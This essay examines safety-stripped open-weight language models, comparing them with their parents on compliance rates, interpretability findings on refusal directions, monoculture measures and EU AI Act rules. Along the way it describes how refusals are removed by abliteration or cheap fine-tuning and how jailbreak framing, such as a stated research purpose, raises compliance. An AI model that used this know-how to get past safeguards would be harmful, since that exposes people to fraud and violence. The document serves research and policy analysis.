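# Safety-Stripped and Uncensored Fine-Tunes as Evidence of Real Behavioural Divergence Between AI Models

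## Safety-stripped models and the question they raise

A safety-stripped model is an AI language model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. It starts as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Companies such as Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral AI publish open-weight models trained to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making explosives. Other people, mostly individuals and small teams, remove that behaviour and publish the altered models, usually on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. By May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Huo Jingnan's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

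Most writing about safety-stripped models concerns misuse, but these models also bear on how much AI models that share an origin really differ. A safety-stripped model usually starts as an exact copy of another model and ends up complying with some requests that the original refuses. How much of the copy has changed depends partly on when refusals were introduced during the original model's development.

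### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts the numbers in two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, and each time the model predicts the next fragment badly, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Most of a model's knowledge of subjects like chemistry or tax law comes from this stage. The resulting pretrained model makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce an answer or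 five more questions of the same kind, because documents on the internet contain both patterns. It also doesn't consistently refuse any kind of request.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into one people can talk to. Developers train it further on example requests with good replies, then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs people prefer and penalise those they do not. The model learns to refuse mostly at this stage, because the examples and ratings include requests the developer wants it to decline. The training is imperfect, so the model still answers some harmful requests and refuses some innocent ones.

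A commercial chatbot usually also has a filter outside the model that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs. A downloaded model may not come with one. Any caution built into the model itself is in its parameters, which the new owner can edit.

Developers usually change a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. They often do this for good reasons, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, at very little cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that stripped most of the safety protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for under 200 dollars. The gap in cost is a first reason to suspect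 that the modification leaves most of the model as it was, but it doesn't prove it, because a cheap change can still have large effects.

The original developer cannot undo any of this either. A company that hosts its own model can correct it for every user at once, but copies of a published model stay on other people's machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. It identifies careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is hardest to remove afterwards. This fits the division between the two stages, because removing a refusal can expose knowledge that the model gained in pretraining but cannot supply knowledge that the developer kept out.

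### Kinds of modified model

A derivative is a model made by altering the parameters of a released model, called its parent. People remove refusals from a parent in two main ways. Abliteration edits the parameters directly, without further training, to suppress the internal activity that refusing depends on. An uncensored fine-tune is a derivative trained further on examples without refusals. The two methods are likely to have different side effects. An edit targets one behaviour and adds no new material, while further training exposes the model to new text, and the model may pick up that text's style, opinions and mistakes. So when an uncensored fine-tune differs from its parent in some respect other than refusing, the missing refusals may not be the cause.

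Some makers use both methods, and some merge a safety-stripped model with other models by combining their parameters. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that the listings for about a fifth of the original safety-stripped models it catalogued did not indicate the technique. The "uncensored" label also reflects the maker's intent as much as the result, because, as Sokhansanj notes, a model presented as uncensored may still refuse some requests.

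Researchers and developers make two other kinds of model that look similar from outside. One is made by adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make a model harmful or bring out its dangerous abilities, so that the people responsible for it can learn the worst it might do in hostile hands. OpenAI, which published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of them did not reach its thresholds for high capability. An abliterated model has only stopped refusing, while an adversarially fine-tuned one may have practised the harmful task itself, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

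The second kind is the helpful-only model, an internal version that a developer has trained to answer every request. The developer may never have taught it to refuse, so it has not necessarily lost anything. Outsiders normally cannot download one. It is useful for comparison but does not add to the number of models in public circulation.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally decline, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or, as NPR mentions, in a poem. It does not change the model's parameters, so the next user who asks plainly will get the usual refusal. A jailbroken model is therefore evidence about one system under unusual prompting. Safety stripping, by contrast, produces a second set of parameters to compare with the original, and the altered model answers direct requests from everyone.

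Compressed copies also need to be separated out, because they inflate the count. To run a model on a laptop, people store each parameter with less precision. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Compression may reduce accuracy somewhat, but it is meant to shrink the file while preserving the model's behaviour. A compressed copy of a safety-stripped model repackages a change that someone else has already made. Researchers who map the field do not always separate these copies from other derived models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the same repository, counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged. That rule is sensible for tracing descent but would be a bad way to count distinct systems, since a single altered model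 could appear several times.

### From hobby projects to automated editing

Safety-stripped models have been on Hugging Face since at least 2023, according to *What Does Abliteration Actually Cost*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The early ones were uncensored fine-tunes, and their best-known maker was Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who worked from Meta's Llama models. Hartford's stated reason was that software running on a person's own computer should do what that person wants. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing power behind one of Hartford's projects. New safety-stripped models tended to appear in waves after each major open-weight release, and Sokhansanj inferred from this that communities already had pipelines ready to modify the next one.

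Direct editing followed in 2024, after researchers found that refusal in the models they studied depended on a single identifiable feature of the model's internal activity. Removing refusal this way took fewer resources than extensive retraining, but it still required someone who understood a model's internals.

That requirement ended in November 2025, when software appeared that automated the edit. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original safety-stripped models a month in the 22 months before, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The count relies on an automated classifier whose accuracy nobody measured, so the exact figures are uncertain, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold increase. On Hugging Face, abliterated models now outnumber those with refusals removed by other methods, according to findings from the research consortium NCITE reported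 by NPR.

By about September 2026, the practice had also become a business. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* described a Palo Alto start-up that offers only AI that does not refuse requests, and whose latest product was an altered version of an open-weight model the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released a month earlier.

### Many systems, or one under many names

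Safety-stripped models are a small fraction of all derivative models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees linking derivatives to their parents. One example is an IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five are fine-tunes and thirteen are compressed copies. Counting the parent, the family has 147 models, but far fewer of them were made through further training.

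Laufer and colleagues also found that models in the same family resemble each other more than randomly paired models do. But they compared the models' published descriptions, such as licence, languages and intended task, not the models' outputs. The family trees show which models were derived from which, but not whether a derived model is a new system in any sense that matters.

If most AI systems descend from a few parents, then, are they many systems or one system under many names?

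This question matters to anyone who expects a future with many distinct AIs that compete and catch one another's mistakes. One model can catch another's mistakes only to the extent that the two fail on different occasions. Suppose two models each overlook one flaw in ten. If their oversights are independent, a flaw gets past both of them one time in a hundred. If the second is a near-copy of the first and overlooks the same flaws, the figure stays at one in ten, and the second review makes people more confident without catching any more flaws. Models have correlated errors when they give the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce. A population of models has only shallow diversity if its members share the same knowledge and weaknesses, however many there are and however much their names or styles differ. There is at least some reason to worry about this, since developers who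 build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including its vulnerabilities to attack, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

People who make safety-stripped models tend instead to regard their work as a source of variety. Hartford wrote that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model", and told 404 Media that Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood should each be able to have an AI with its own values. The developer of one automated removal tool made a related argument to NPR, that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. Hartford's hope, at least, depends on the altered copy being a different system in some substantial way.

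On the face of it, this is real behavioural divergence. Many fine-tuned copies differ from their parents in tone or specialism, which a sceptic can dismiss as style. It is harder to dismiss a derivative that helps with a fraud when its parent refuses. The gap is typically wide. In Sokhansanj's tests, modified models complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests and unmodified ones with about 19 per cent. On such requests, two assistants built separately by rival companies at enormous expense may well behave more alike than a parent and its own derivative, which cost two hundred dollars to make. Anyone who holds that fine-tuned copies are much the same system has to explain this difference.

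One possible explanation starts from Hartford's remark that "the information is already in the base model". If that is right, the parent and the derivative know the same things but differ in what they will say. This is a difference in disposition, meaning a stable tendency in what a model chooses or says, rather than in what it is able to do. Similarly, if two pharmacists trained from the same faulty textbook, one may turn away a customer without a prescription while the other serves him, but both will get the same dose wrong. They count as two independent opinions if the customer wants to know who will sell him the drug, but not if he wants to know how much of it is safe to take.

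## What makes two AI systems different

A modified copy of a language model can differ from the original in at least five ways that bear on whether it is a new system: which requests it fulfils, how it otherwise tends to behave, what it knows and can do, which mistakes it makes, and whose purposes it serves. Some of these can change without the others, just as a pharmacist can become less willing to sell a drug without forgetting its safe dose.

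### Five kinds of difference

An accountancy firm might start with two identical copies of an open-weight model, use them to advise clients on tax, and make one change at a time to one of the copies.

If a firm removes the refusals from one of two identical copies of a model, that copy will help a client draft false invoices, while the other will refuse. Both may still give the same correct answers about tax law and make the same mistake about the same clause. Researchers measure the difference in refusals with the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

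Refusing is a disposition, but it is useful to treat it separately from the others because safety stripping targets refusals. Two copies that fulfil the same requests can still differ in their other dispositions. For example, where the law is unclear, one may habitually recommend the cautious reading and the other the reading that saves the client money, even though both have the same information about the law.

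The two copies would differ in ability if the firm trained one of them to read receipts in Polish as well. Both would still give the same answers to questions in English, including the same wrong answers, but only one could read Polish receipts.

An overall score hides differences in which questions two models get wrong. If two copies of a model each answer 80 out of 100 test questions correctly, they may fail the same 20 questions or 20 different ones. Asking both copies helps only in the second case, where at least one is right on every question. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of measurement. A capability profile records a model's level of ability in several broad domains, and an item-by-item comparison records how often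 two models answer the same question alike. The two measurements are largely unrelated. A modified model can keep its parent's profile while giving different answers, or it can match its parent on every question up to some level of difficulty and do much better on harder ones.

Finally, a tax authority could download the same file and use it to look for evasion, while the firm uses it to reduce its clients' tax bills. The parameters would be identical, but people would give the model conflicting purposes through the instructions they write and the records and tools they connect. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that anyone assessing the diversity of AI agents should compare the complete set-up, including instructions, memory and tools, rather than the model alone. By that standard, the tax authority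 and the firm would have different systems built on the same file.

These differences often occur together. A copy that learns new law will stop making some mistakes, and an owner with unusual purposes may pay for unusual training. But any one of them can occur without the others, so evidence of a difference in refusals is not by itself evidence of a difference in anything else.

### The argument from safety-stripped models

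Safety-stripped models suggest an argument against the charge that AI models differ only superficially. The version below is a reconstruction. Hartford, for example, defends uncensored models in the hope that modification can give every group a model with its own values, but he does not infer this from refusals.

1. One parent model yields derivatives that respond in opposite ways to harmful requests.
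2. A difference of that kind is a real difference between systems.
3. So descent from a common parent does not make diversity shallow.

A critic can object to the word "opposite", but the argument works just as well with "very different". In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of unsafe requests on average and modified ones with 80.0 per cent. Suppose, for simplicity, that those averages describe one parent and one derivative, and that the derivative complies with everything its parent complies with. The two then respond alike to 39.2 per cent of harmful requests (19.2 per cent that both comply with and 20.0 per cent that both refuse) and differently to 60.8 per cent. Jailbreaking the parent can shrink the gap further, so the critic may conclude that the two models have the same behaviour available and differ in how easily a user can get at it. This is a fair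 correction, but a gap of 60.8 points is still very large.

The claim that such a gap is a real difference between systems is easier to challenge, because the size of the gap depends on which requests are counted. Suppose that 1 per cent of all requests are harmful and that the two models treat the other 99 per cent identically. Of the 100 harmful requests in every 10,000, the parent fulfils about 19 and the derivative 80, so they differ on about 61, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points over all traffic. Someone who picked a conversation at random could almost never tell which model had produced it.

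Whether 60.8 or 0.6 is the better measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. An office manager choosing software for ordinary correspondence can reasonably treat the models as interchangeable, but a police force worried about fraud cannot, because fraudsters don't send a random sample of requests. An insurer might prefer the ratio of the damage the two models cause. If every fulfilled harmful request does the same damage and ordinary requests do none, the derivative causes about four times as much damage as its parent, whether harmful requests are one in a hundred or one in a million. The difference is therefore real for some purposes and negligible for others, and a claim that two models are "the same" or "different" is incomplete without a stated purpose.

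The argument is missing a step, so a reader can accept that the difference is real and still reject the conclusion. Whether diversity is shallow depends on what knowledge and weaknesses the models share, and the first two steps concern only what the models are willing to do. A refusal and a plan for a fraud have almost nothing in common as texts, but Tieman and Markou point out that models can produce answers with different meanings while sharing the regularities that generate them. To reach the conclusion, a defender would have to add the empirical claim that models which differ in what they refuse also differ in what they get wrong. The compliance rates don't support that claim, but they do show that copies of one model can differ in a way that matters.

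An experiment unrelated to refusals provides better support for the conclusion. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) started with identical copies of one small pretrained model and trained each copy on a separate slice of the same body of text. The copies then generated new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and used to train the copies again, for ten rounds. Models trained repeatedly on model-generated text tend to get worse. Hodel and West compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 copies, holding the total amount of text fixed, and measured how well each group predicted human writing.

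The single model did best only in the first few rounds. Over all ten rounds, the group of four did best in both model families tested, and the benefit of having several models grew with larger models and more text. The copies were evidently not redundant, even though they shared an origin.

Hodel and West's measure of diversity can't show by itself that the copies differed usefully, because with equal weights it returns the number of models. It counts sixteen copies as sixteen, even though sorting them by whether they refuse would give at most two types. The evidence that they differed usefully is that the groups predicted better. That evidence comes from one task and from models of at most a few hundred million parameters, and each copy had learned from different text. An abliterated model hasn't learned from any new text, so the result is stronger evidence of useful differences for derivatives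 made by further training.

### Different responses to the same shock

Ecologists distinguish functional diversity from response diversity to specify more exactly which differences protect a system. Functional diversity is variety in the jobs that the parts do. In a meadow, for example, some species pollinate flowers and others break down dead leaves. Response diversity is variety in how parts that do the same job react to a shock. If one species of bee stops flying in a cold spring and another keeps flying, the flowers still get pollinated. Ten species that all stop flying at the same temperature would protect against the cold no better than one. Tieman and Markou apply the distinction to language models and argue that an extra model that shares the others' weaknesses adds no real redundancy.

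The response diversity between a parent model and its safety-stripped copy depends on the shock. Suppose both advise doctors, and the shock is a false drug claim that was common in their pretraining text. Removing the copy's refusals does not correct the claim, so both models are likely to repeat it.

Now suppose the shock is a wave of malicious requests, and a company blocks any request that either model refuses. The two models respond differently, but the copy is little use as a backup. With Sokhansanj's averages, the parent alone blocks 80.8 per cent of the requests. If the copy complies with every request its parent complies with, adding it blocks no more. Even if the copy's refusals were unrelated to its parent's, the pair would block only about 84.6 per cent.

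A safety-stripped copy is a good backup when its parent model refuses too much. If a toxicologist asks about lethal doses and the parent misclassifies the question as a threat, the copy can still answer. This is an example of response diversity, because the two models do the same job and one keeps working when the other stops. It is the strongest argument for treating safety-stripped models as a source of useful variety, but it applies only when the parent fails by refusing.

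### How much agreement is too much

Researchers usually test whether models share weaknesses by checking whether the models agree more than a chosen baseline predicts. They call this excess agreement "monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed that the choice of baseline can determine whether researchers find monoculture.

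A common baseline uses only the models' accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their successes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, for an expected agreement of 68 per cent. Agreement above that suggests shared weaknesses.

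Suppose two models both answer the easy half of a test correctly, and each gets 60 per cent of the hard half right, independently of the other. Each model scores 80 per cent overall. They agree on all of the easy questions and 52 per cent of the hard ones, or 76 per cent in total. That is eight points more than the 68 per cent expected if each model independently had an 80 per cent chance on every question. The models have no connection with each other, so the extra agreement comes entirely from the mix of questions.

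Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters with two collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 72 models and one from 451. When they added the difficulty of each question to the baseline, the apparent excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. So an analyst can't conclude that models are independent just because adding enough factors to the baseline makes the excess agreement disappear.

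Measured agreement also depends on which models are included in the analysis. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement among OpenAI's models when they analysed those models alone, but it appeared when they added other developers' models. Nobody knows in advance how difficult a question is, so the analysis has to estimate difficulty from how many models fail it. If every model in the sample shares a weakness, the questions affected by it look hard. The weakness can be detected only by adding a model that answers those questions easily.

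A researcher who compared a parent model only with fifty of its safety-stripped derivatives could find no sign of monoculture because all fifty-one had the same blind spots. The comparison needs models from unrelated families. Jo and colleagues also advise evaluators to decide beforehand which causes of agreement the baseline may explain away, including shared architecture and training. A study of whether common descent makes diversity shallow has to leave descent out of the baseline, which would otherwise explain away the effect being studied. Jo and colleagues found that the models in the larger of their two collections, most of them open-weight, clustered by origin rather than by subject specialism, and concluded that some monoculture there was real.

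### Whether uniformity does harm

Even real monoculture may be less harmful than the farming comparison suggests. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider a job market in which every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm. They argue that the number of jobs stays the same, so an applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, contrary to the best-known objection that the applicant will be rejected everywhere. Once the first firm hires its top-ranked applicant, the runner-up becomes the next firm's top choice. With three applicants, two jobs and random rankings, each applicant has a one in three chance of being left without a job, whether the firms share a ranking or use their own. A shared algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find and correct, because all the outcomes come from one ranking.

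They also consider whether a shared algorithm leaves applicants too little control over their prospects, or makes the system too easy to game, and find that these considerations count both for and against a shared algorithm. They take more seriously a third objection, that several different algorithms can pool their information and try out unfamiliar kinds of candidate, while a single algorithm of the same quality can't. They reply that one could combine all the algorithms into a single "ensemble" that does at least as well, though they doubt whether this is practical.

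Hedden and Raghavan's reply about jobs is convincing where the number of places to fill is fixed, but it doesn't carry over to models that check each other's work. If two reviewers miss the same flaw in a bridge design, that doesn't cause another flaw to be caught, so the total number of missed flaws goes up. The objection that matters for reviewers is the one about information, which Hedden and Raghavan largely accept. Using an ensemble doesn't remove the need for diversity either, because combining algorithms helps only if they differ. Having one algorithm to correct is also less of an advantage with open-weight models, since nobody can correct all the copies at once.

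### A legal test case

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content, among other duties. The EU has therefore had to distinguish modified models from new ones, so that regulators know whether someone who modifies another provider's model has become a provider too.

In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said that modifiers count as providers only if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations when the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ when it isn't. The Commission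 expects modifications on this scale to change a model significantly, and acknowledges that few currently reach it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the same threshold more firmly. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original training compute. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

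A model whose safety training has been cheaply stripped out is not a new model under the compute criterion. Abliteration involves no further training, so it uses almost none of the computation that the criterion counts. Uncensored fine-tuning uses some, but far less than the required third of the original training compute. Even if the original training cost only $1 million, a third of that would be more than 1,600 times the $200 that safety stripping can cost.

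The Commission also treats everything the original provider does to a model, from the start of the main pretraining run onwards, as part of one model's lifecycle. A pretrained model that doesn't consistently refuse anything is therefore legally the same model as the cautious assistant the company makes from it. Under this approach, an outsider who removes the assistant's refusals using little compute hasn't made a new model either.

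However, computation measures the effort put into a modification, and doesn't measure any of the five kinds of difference. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered using computation, cost or quantity of data as a stand-in for changed behaviour, and concluded that regulators would first need experiments to show how these relate to behaviour for each method of modification. They lean towards comparing capability profiles. Suppose a parent scores 6, 5, 7 and 4 in four domains and its safety-stripped copy scores 6, 5, 6.8 and 4. Adding up the differences gives a distance of 0.2, so the copy would probably count as the same model. But they note that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest that a fuller profile could include tendencies too. The copy might well count as a new model under that profile. They regard the choice between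 measures as normative, with no objectively correct threshold.

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, warn that the Commission's compute threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. Endal and colleagues report that Hacker and Holweg count jailbreaking by changing a model's parameters as a substantial modification, which would seem to cover safety stripping. The Commission's wording allows that result, because its underlying test mentions systemic risk and the compute figure is only an indication.

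The classification also affects who is responsible for compliance. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick interprets the guidelines as implying that when a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible for the modified model, even if it had no part in the modification. On this reading, a company could remain responsible for a copy that someone modified specifically to remove the company's safeguards. Orrick sees an exception where the modifier markets the model under their own name or trademark.

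## Refusal: how far it changes and what it rests on

The argument from safety-stripped models starts with the claim that a parent model and its derivative respond very differently to harmful requests. The averages behind that claim come from one experiment on 25 models, in which modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of such requests and unmodified models with 19.2 per cent. The experiment shows a wide gap between the two groups, but it is weaker evidence about the gap between any one parent and its own derivative, and it does not show what changed inside the derivative.

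### The size of the gap

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj collected records of 8,608 modified models from Hugging Face and picked 20 to test, favouring the largest and most recent in each family that would run on high-end consumer hardware. Five unmodified models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral AI served as controls. Every model received the same 50 requests, on subjects such as fraud, disinformation, discrimination and evading regulation. All but three were plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model. An AI model wrote the first drafts and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided the public test sets that safety researchers normally use, because makers of uncensored models may have trained on them, in which case the results would have exaggerated how compliant the models are in general.

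GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sorted the answers. On a sample of 300 that Sokhansanj also sorted by hand, the two agreed 99.7 per cent of the time about whether the model had complied, so marking errors can't account for much of the result. The definition of compliance matters more. An answer that gave part of what the user wanted counted the same as one that gave all of it, so the modified models' 80.0 per cent compliance rate includes partial answers. Gibberish counted as non-compliance, which slightly lowers that rate. About 3 per cent of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, compared with none of the unmodified models'.

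The gap is wide compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was 11.4 points for modified models and 12.0 for unmodified ones. Size made no systematic difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. One of the five unmodified models, which DeepSeek made by training a smaller Alibaba model on text from its own larger reasoning model, complied with 39 per cent of the requests. The other four complied with 18 per cent or less. Without the outlier, the unmodified average would fall to about 14 per cent.

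Compliance also varied widely between kinds of request. For harmful instructions, including help with fraud, it rose from almost zero to over 75 per cent. It rose least for requests for biased or discriminatory material, and Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals care less about that category. In some categories the unmodified models were already fairly compliant, partly because the test included political requests that are sensitive only under Chinese law. Many developers never meant their models to refuse those requests, so the 19.2 per cent only partly reflects failed safeguards.

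Stripped models also seem to keep some of their parents' pattern of refusals. Modified models descended from DeepSeek's complied with 50 per cent of the general requests, 74 per cent of those based on Chinese regulation and 80 per cent of those based on EU regulation. Modified models with American or French parents instead complied more readily with the China-specific requests than with the EU-specific ones. With so few models per family, this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if stripping weakens the parent's pattern without erasing it.

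The main weakness for this report is that the 60.8-point gap is between group averages rather than between parents and their modified copies, because only a handful of the 20 modified models had their parent among the five controls.

A pilot counter-terrorism benchmark in 2026 found a gap in the same direction. It covered 27 models and nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorist activity. The two safety-stripped models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests, though two models are too few to generalise from. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of answers were full refusals. In another 15 per cent, the model opened by refusing or warning about the danger and then supplied the content anyway, so a model can evidently identify a request as harmful and still fulfil it. Compliance across the group rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the user's stated reason changed from causing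 harm to doing research, even though the technical content stayed the same. An intact model therefore has no single compliance rate, and the gap between it and a stripped copy depends on how people ask.

### Parents compared with their own copies

A cleaner test is to give one model the same requests before and after removing its refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with three open-weight models of similar size: OLMo-3 from the research institute Ai2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. It also tested each model's moral judgement with 48 forced-choice scenarios.

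| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Moral judgements correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

Qwen2.5 went from refusing every harmful request in the test to refusing none, while Llama 3.1 still refused nearly half. In a fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the same general approach reversed at most 4 per cent of refusals unless it also wrecked the model's output.

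Closely related models can differ just as much. According to *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), the same removal method cut refusals from 95 to 13 per cent in one small model but only from 95 to 89 per cent in a related one. Removal probably works less consistently than the popular models on Hugging Face suggest, because makers have little reason to publish failed attempts.

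When removing refusal works, it takes little time or money, which is odd given that the developer may have spent months and a great deal of money on the post-training that taught the model to refuse.

### Why refusal comes away so easily

A language model turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers, then revises the list layer by layer to predict the next fragment. In models of the size in the table, the list has roughly 4,000 entries. Researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions and look for directions in which the points for one kind of text differ from the points for another. If texts about right and wrong consistently lie further along some direction than neutral texts do, the model represents the difference between them, whether or not this affects what it writes.

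To compare two directions, *a* and *b*, researchers take the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles, with no overlap. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to right angles, so even a small positive value can be larger than expected by chance.

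Reblitz-Richardson used versions of OLMo-3 that Ai2 published from many points during training to work out when the model acquired its moral representations and when it acquired its refusals. The moral measure came from three text collections containing short stories about moral choices, fables, and everyday statements about right and wrong. Each collection gave one direction that separated moral from neutral text, and the three directions together define a small region that Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace. After the first 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace already had a similarity of 0.869 to its state at the end of pretraining, and by the end this had risen to 0.999. The first stage of post-training turned the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, and the later stages left it there. A simple classifier given only the model's internal activity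 could tell moral from neutral text with 100 per cent accuracy in all 25 saved versions.

Refusal has a different history, with only a faint precursor in the pretrained model. In the finished model, one direction separates requests that it refuses from requests that it answers. The obvious candidate for a precursor is the direction that already separates harmful from harmless requests in the pretrained model, but the similarity between the two is only 0.155. Chance alone would give about 0.012, and a stricter baseline, which accounts for the model's activity being spread unevenly across its dimensions, gives 0.070. The precursor wasn't growing into the refusal mechanism either, because the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the last 13 versions of the model saved during pretraining.

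Reblitz-Richardson centres the argument on the contrast between 0.999 and 0.155, which is somewhat unfair. The first figure compares two stages of pretraining, where the last versions are bound to resemble the end point, while the second compares the pretrained model with the finished assistant. The moral figure for that second comparison is 0.757. Post-training turned the moral representation by about 41 degrees, while the refusal direction lies about 81 degrees from its supposed precursor. The difference is still large and supports the same conclusion, that post-training adjusted an existing moral representation and built most of the refusal mechanism from scratch.

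It is uncertain how far "from scratch" holds for other models. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that pretrained models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, which suggests that post-training amplifies existing machinery. That work predates OLMo-3, so the two findings may describe different models. They may also differ less than they seem to, since the precursor in OLMo-3 is weak but about twice as strong as the stricter baseline.

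When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, refusals on a mixed set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25 per cent to zero. Moral judgement barely changed, at 0.73 against 0.75, a difference of one scenario out of 48. (The table's figures come from a harder set of requests and a different measure of judgement, which improved by two scenarios.) The classifier still distinguished moral from neutral text every time. Only about a tenth of the refusal direction's length lies inside the moral subspace, which helps to explain these results, since deleting the direction removes almost nothing from the subspace.

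### What a refusal responds to

The refusal mechanism might take input from the moral subspace even if refusal and moral judgement overlap little. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one might ask for help stealing from an employer and the other for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. Copying internal activity from one request into the model's processing of the other shifts two signals, one that leads towards refusing and one towards a moral verdict. The experiment then limited the copying to a few directions in the moral subspace and measured what fraction of each shift remained.

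If *k* is the number of directions copied, the fraction for moral judgement rose from 0.05 at *k* = 1 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66 at *k* = 3, 8 and 16. The fraction for refusal went from 0.03 to 0.27 and then stopped rising, at 0.22 and 0.24. A simple formula fits the results well:

R_refusal(*k*) ≈ min(0.25, R_judgement(*k*)).

The subspace that OLMo-3 uses for moral judgement accounts for at most about a quarter of what drives its refusals. Copying only the single direction that marks a request as harmful shifted refusal about as much as copying the whole moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model responds to a narrow cue for harm and not to the much richer information the model uses when asked whether an act is wrong.

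Before anyone had altered OLMo-3, it complied with 77 per cent of requests whose moral content it had represented correctly and 73 per cent of those where it hadn't. If its refusals depended on moral comprehension, it should have fulfilled fewer harmful requests when it understood them better. Removing refusals from this model therefore breaks a link between moral comprehension and refusal that was already weak.

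The experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, so its evidence is limited. The levelling-off in refusal appeared in the original 23 pairs, but the 19 pairs added as a replication were inconclusive on their own. In a related comparison of how far the two signals shifted, the confidence interval for the difference included zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle it. Another intervention on the same refusal direction changed about half of OLMo-3's decisions, more of them towards refusing than complying. The direction clearly affects refusal, but not every intervention on it simply switches refusal on or off.

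### Families where the separation is less clean

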